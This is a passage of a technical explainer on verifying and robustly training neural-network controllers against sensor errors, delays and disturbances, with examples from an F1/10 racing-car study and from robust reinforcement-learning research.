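The last column gives the false impression that gusts are the problem. A search for failures would give the same impression, because it could use pushes of 0.54, which no gust delivers. The recorded differences reveal the fault. Each sensor error appears in two neighbouring differences with opposite signs, so neighbouring differences tend to have opposite signs. If the sensor errors and gusts are uniform and independent at each step, the correlation between neighbouring differences is about −0.45. With independent gusts and a perfect sensor, it would be zero.

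### Testing channels, then tightening the computation

If sensor error is the cause, the engineer can rerun the analysis with the error in one channel at a time set to zero. For the vehicle with measured position and speed, errors of up to 0.05 in both readings gave a half-width of 0.11 in speed after one step. A perfect position sensor reduces this to 0.09, and a perfect speed sensor to 0.06, so money is better spent on improving the speed sensor. In a nonlinear loop the channels' effects may not add, so runs with error in only one channel at a time are useful too. The aircraft collision-avoidance test, where the direction reading mattered most, used both kinds of run.

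Tighter bounds are worth the computing time only after that. A quick way to find the source of the looseness is to sample many readings from one box, record the network's commands and compare their range with the verifier's bounds. If the two ranges nearly match, the looseness comes from the plant or from the shape of the sets, and a better network verifier will change little.

Splitting the starting set into smaller pieces often shows whether a verification failure comes from the controller or from a loose computation. For one double-pendulum controller, CORA returned no answer after 5.6 seconds. CROWN-Reach split the starting box into 225 pieces and verified the controller in 67 seconds, and JuliaReach needed 72 pieces and 14 minutes. CORA therefore returned no answer because its computation was loose, not because the controller was weak.

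For the spacecraft-docking benchmark, the cause is still unknown. Simulated runs look safe, but CORA's reachable set grows out of control. JuliaReach proves the requirement only when the range of starting velocities is halved. Sasaki and colleagues attribute the problem to the requirement, a speed limit that depends nonlinearly on the distance to the other spacecraft.

### Faults that make the region too large

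A region that is too large is more dangerous than one that is too small, because the tool reports success and nobody looks further. Several modelling faults can make a region too large, and each is visible in the computed sets or in recordings of the real system.

One possible cause of a region that is too small is that the sensor error was modelled only at the start. In that case, the later reachable sets hardly change when the engineer doubles the sensor limit. The fault is obvious when the loop starts from a single point. With sensor errors of up to 0.2 at every step, the one-state loop's reachable set should have a half-width of 0.2 after one step and 0.24 after two. If the engineer has only widened the starting set by 0.2, the half-widths are 0.04 and 0.008.

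Modelling a bias as independent noise makes the computed failure probability too low. In recordings, the failures cluster in a few runs. The engineer can check for a bias by averaging the sensor error over each run. If errors are uniform within ±0.2 and independent, averages over 100 readings have a standard deviation of only about 0.012. If the averages vary by 0.1 from run to run, most of the error is bias.

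A noise bound fitted to clean data fails when conditions change. New errors then fall outside the bound far more often than its stated coverage allows, usually in the same places or lighting. Checking the bound on more data from the original conditions won't reveal this.

Another mistake is to judge safety by the measured state instead of the true state. Suppose the sensor in the one-state loop always reads 0.2 too high. The controller then holds the true state at −0.25, but the reading is −0.05. A requirement to stay within 0.1 of the target seems to hold when checked against the readings, but the true state violates it at every step. The symptom is that the system performs much better according to its own log than according to an independent instrument. The engineer should check that the unsafe set in the verification file refers to x and not to the network's input.

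A delay left out of the model shows up as oscillation that the model doesn't predict. If the command in the one-state loop uses the previous reading, the equation near the target becomes x_next = 1.2x − x_previous. Even without noise, the state oscillates around the target, repeating about every seven steps, and never settles. The engineer can include the delay by storing the previous reading as an extra state.

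Delay can matter more than noise in legged robots, because a late correction to a balancing gait makes the robot fall. In *RobustRLlib*, a benchmark of controllers trained to withstand disturbances, delay cut a simulated hopping robot's score by about two-thirds (Chen, Hu and colleagues, 2026).

### The racing car and its reflective hallway

In *Case Study*, Ivanov, Carpenter and colleagues (2020) compared a proof with the behaviour of a real F1/10 car, a one-tenth-scale racing car. The car drove round a right-angled bend in a hallway at up to about 2.4 m/s. A neural network steered it using only 21 of the 1,081 distances its LiDAR could measure.

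The proof covered a 20 cm range of starting positions and seven seconds of driving, and required the car never to come within 0.3 m of a wall. The team ran the tool Verisig separately on pieces of the starting range no more than 0.5 cm wide. For the controllers it verified, the average time per piece ranged from one to six and a half hours. Verisig verified ten of the 12 controllers with 21 LiDAR rays. In the model, the car's position and heading determined every LiDAR distance exactly, so the sensor error v was zero.

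The team then measured the real sensor with the car standing still. More than 90% of the rays that returned normally matched the model to within 5 cm. But shiny surfaces deflected some rays, and the sensor reported open space where there was a wall. A noise bound of 5 cm would have covered most of the normal readings but not the errors of several metres from deflected rays.

Each controller drove the car ten times with most of the reflective surfaces covered and ten times in the ordinary hallway. A run counted as safe if the car didn't hit a wall.

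| Controllers | Safe runs, surfaces covered | Safe runs, ordinary hallway |
|---|---|---|
| Four verified, trained with the algorithm DDPG | 35 of 40 | 14 of 40 |
| Six verified, trained with the algorithm TD3 | 55 of 60 | 50 of 60 |
| Two that Verisig could not verify | 19 of 20 | 8 of 20 |

The verified controllers were safe in 90 of 100 runs with the surfaces covered and 64 of 100 with them uncovered, whereas the proof implies 100 in both cases. These figures overstate how often the controllers met the proved requirement, because a car that passed 10 cm from a wall broke it but still counted as safe. Ivanov and colleagues conclude that verification correlates strongly with safety when no reflections occur. The covered hallway is weak evidence for this, since the two unverified controllers did at least as well there.

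How difficult a controller was to verify may have been more informative about its safety than whether it was verified. Seven of the verified controllers needed pieces no smaller than 0.5 cm, and they were safe in 52 of 70 ordinary runs. The other three needed pieces of 0.2 cm and were safe in 12 of 30. Ivanov and colleagues interpret the need for small pieces as a sign that a network is sensitive to its input. However, the three controllers that needed them were all trained with DDPG, so the training algorithm could also explain the difference.

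The team reproduced the crashes in simulation with a better fault model, which removed five random rays near the bend. Under this model, four of the verified controllers were safe in 24%, 51%, 75% and 83% of runs. On the real car, the same four were safe in 0, 4, 9 and 9 runs out of 10. To prove safety against this fault, a verifier would have to cover all 20,349 ways of losing five of the 21 rays, or let each ray take any value between the true distance and the sensor's maximum of 5 m.

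### Retuning, better sensors and old proofs

The right fix for a real weakness depends on the noise that causes it. In the taxiing study, new steering gains were enough to restore the proof. But a gain that works well for one kind of noise can work poorly for another, as in the one-state loop with gain k. In this table, "spread" is the standard deviation of the state divided by that of the noise, assuming the errors are independent at each step.

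| Effect near the target | k = 0.4 | k = 1.2 |
|---|---|---|
| Spread from random sensor error | 0.67 | 1.20 |
| Spread from random process noise | 1.67 | 1.00 |
| Worst-case distance, sensor error up to 0.2 | 0.40 | 0.24 |
| Worst-case distance, process noise up to 0.2 | 1.00 | 0.20 |

A gain near 0.4 is best for random sensor errors because it averages them out, while 1.2 is best for random gusts. In the worst case, 1.2 is better for both. An engineer who retunes the controller on random sensor noise may therefore make the worst-case proof harder.

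A better sensor reduces only the part of the problem caused by v. In this loop, it would shrink the residual set but leave the safe starts unchanged. Changing the surroundings can also help, as covering the racing car's reflective surfaces did.

Every repair changes the closed loop, so the old proof no longer applies automatically. *VeRecycle* (Lutz, Spaan and Lukina, 2025) shows how to keep part of a probabilistic certificate when the change affects only a known region. If the certificate proved a success probability of ρ, and its lowest value in the changed region is m, with m at least 1, the new guarantee is the smaller of ρ and 1 − 1/m. This is because the system enters the region with probability at most 1/m, and the calculation counts every visit as a failure. In the paper's example, a robot's guarantee falls from 88% to 70% after an obstacle appears in a nearby room.

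Their model has random process noise but no sensor error. The argument doesn't depend on behaviour inside the region, so it should also cover a sensor fault that occurs only there. The argument wouldn't have helped with the racing car, because the car had to drive past the reflective surfaces.

### An opponent that alters readings and one that alters the plant

If retuning isn't enough, the engineer can retrain the network to tolerate the noise. Researchers usually describe this with a Markov decision process, in which an agent in state s takes an action a, receives a reward R and moves to a next state s′ with probability p(s′|s, a). The controller is the agent's policy π, its rule for choosing actions.

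Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2020), in *Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning against Adversarial Perturbations on State Observations*, define a state-adversarial decision process. An opponent shows the agent a false state ŝ from a set B(s) of permitted readings. The agent acts on ŝ, but the plant continues from the true state s, like a car that plans its route from a wrong GPS position. For a fixed policy, the worst-case value of a state, which is its expected total reward with later rewards discounted by a factor γ, satisfies

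V(s) = min over ŝ in B(s) of Σₐ π(a|ŝ) Σₛ′ p(s′|s, a)[R + γV(s′)]

In a robust decision process, the agent sees s correctly and the opponent chooses the transition probabilities p from a set. This suits process noise and errors in the plant's mass or friction:

V(s) = Σₐ π(a|s) × min over p of Σₛ′ p(s′|s, a)[R + γV(s′)]

When the policy is fixed, as in verification, a computer can solve both equations by applying each one repeatedly. They differ when the engineer looks for the best policy. In a robust decision process, the agent knows its state and can choose the best action there. *Robust Markov Decision Process* (2018) explains that if the opponent also chooses separately for every state and action, a condition called rectangularity, some optimal policy needs neither memory nor randomness. *Robust Markov Decision Processes* (Grand-Clément, 2026) shows how this condition makes such a policy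 efficient to compute.

A gust that can take any value at each step satisfies this condition, but an unknown constant mass doesn't, because it links the transitions in all states. *Dynamic Programming-Compatible Uncertainty Sets in Robust Markov Decision Processes* (2024) gives an example without rectangularity in which the only optimal policy depends on the history.

When readings are altered, a controller may have to use the same action in several states, as with the vehicle that read an offset of 0 in front of the obstacle. Zhang and colleagues prove that there may then be no memoryless policy that is best for every state, and that a random policy can beat every deterministic one. In their three-state example, the policy that is best with correct readings earns no reward when the opponent shows it the wrong states, while a policy that ignores its reading and acts at random still earns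 some.

Memory helps because earlier readings narrow down the true state. Zhang and colleagues (2021) show this with an agent that crosses a grid to reach a target. An opponent who shifts the reading by one cell can repeatedly drive the agent into traps. The agent uses an exact table instead of a neural network, so smoothing a network would not have fixed this weakness. A policy that remembers past readings and actions withstands the same opponent. If the opponent acts on the plant instead and its strategy is fixed, the agent faces an ordinary decision process and needs no memory. The drawback of adding memory is that the verifier has to include it in the state.

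The 2020 study also bounds the harm from misreadings. The loss in value is at most α times the largest change that a misreading can cause in the probabilities of the actions, where

α = 2[1 + γ/(1 − γ)²] × the largest possible reward

For γ = 0.99, α is about 19,800 times the largest reward, while two values can't differ by more than 200 times that reward. The bound is therefore informative only if misreadings change the action probabilities by less than about 1%. It is more useful as a reason to penalise such changes during training, as Zhang and colleagues do. Their penalty made controllers significantly harder to attack.

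### Training on whole sets of readings

Training against particular attacks doesn't necessarily make a controller easier to verify. *Training Verifiably Robust Agents Using Set-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Wendl, Koller et al., 2024) compared three attack-based methods with ordinary training. Each method produced controllers that resisted its own attack, but their computed worst-case reward over all permitted readings was no better than that of ordinary controllers.

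Their alternative uses the whole set at each training step:

1. Draw a box around the current state with the width of the allowed sensor error.
2. Pass the box through the network to get a set that contains every possible command.
3. Apply the command at the centre of this set to the simulated plant.
4. Update the network to increase the reward and shrink the set of commands.

With a smaller set, misreadings disturb the plant less and the verifier carries forward less over-approximation. On their benchmarks, which added sensor error at every step, the team could verify the resulting controllers for errors up to nine times as large as before. On the navigation task, the faster version of the method took 4.35 seconds per ten training rounds, compared with 2.35 seconds for ordinary training.

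The ARCH-COMP 2026 navigation benchmark compares an ordinary controller with a set-trained one. A robot has to avoid a square obstacle and be in the goal region after six seconds.

| Tool | Ordinary training | Set-based training |
|---|---|---|
| CORA | 411.6 s | 2.3 s |
| CROWN-Reach | 134.9 s | 22.5 s |
| JuliaReach | Not verified | 7.6 s |
| immrax | No result given | 32.6 s |

CORA could verify the ordinary controller only by repeatedly splitting the starting set. CROWN-Reach split it into 640 pieces for the ordinary controller and 25 for the set-trained one. The times show that set-based training tightens the computation, but not how much sensor error either controller tolerates, because both receive the exact state in this benchmark.

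The method can make a controller too cautious. Wendl and colleagues' most robust drone controller reached its target height more slowly. The version of the method that penalises only the set of commands can do worse than ordinary training when errors are small. Penalising the response to misreadings may also weaken the response to gusts, as lowering the gain did in the one-state loop.

Training also needs a suitable noise level. According to *Reward-Preserving Attacks For Robust Reinforcement Learning* (2026), an opponent that is too strong can make the task unsolvable, so the agent stops learning, while the agent learns little from one that is too weak. Ivanov and colleagues had a related problem with the racing car. They added measurement noise during training but couldn't get a controller to withstand missing rays, because a missing ray changes the reading so much. They suggest a network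 with memory as a possible solution.

### Whether robustness carries over

Robustness to one kind of noise only partly carries over to another. *Trajectory Entropy Reinforcement Learning for Predictable and Robust Control* (2025) tested a method that favours predictable motion on six simulated movement tasks. The method beat all the alternatives when the robot's mass changed or noise affected its actions, but under sensor noise it beat them only when the noise was small. Robustness carries over more often between disturbances to the plant. *Off-Policy Actor-Critic for Adversarial Observation Robustness* (2025) describes methods that train controllers against an opponent's forces and also make them more robust to changes in friction or mass.

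Chen and colleagues made the broadest comparison, testing 14 robust methods and two ordinary ones against separate disturbances. Training with varied physical parameters worked best against changes in the plant and against delay. A method that trains against altered readings did best against both sensor errors and altered actions. Among methods that learn from a fixed set of recordings, the best one varied with the disturbance. Methods did not reliably do best against the noise they were designed for.

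These rankings partly reflect other differences between the methods. The method that did best under sensor errors used a network with memory and about five million training steps, while the one that did best under changes in the plant used a different learning algorithm and one million steps.

Chen and colleagues also combined disturbances, using the strongest method of each type. On both tasks, the combination reduced performance more than any single disturbance, and both controllers fell below half their normal score. An engineer who expects gusts and sensor errors together therefore has to train and verify with both at once, since a controller that handles each one separately may not handle the combination.
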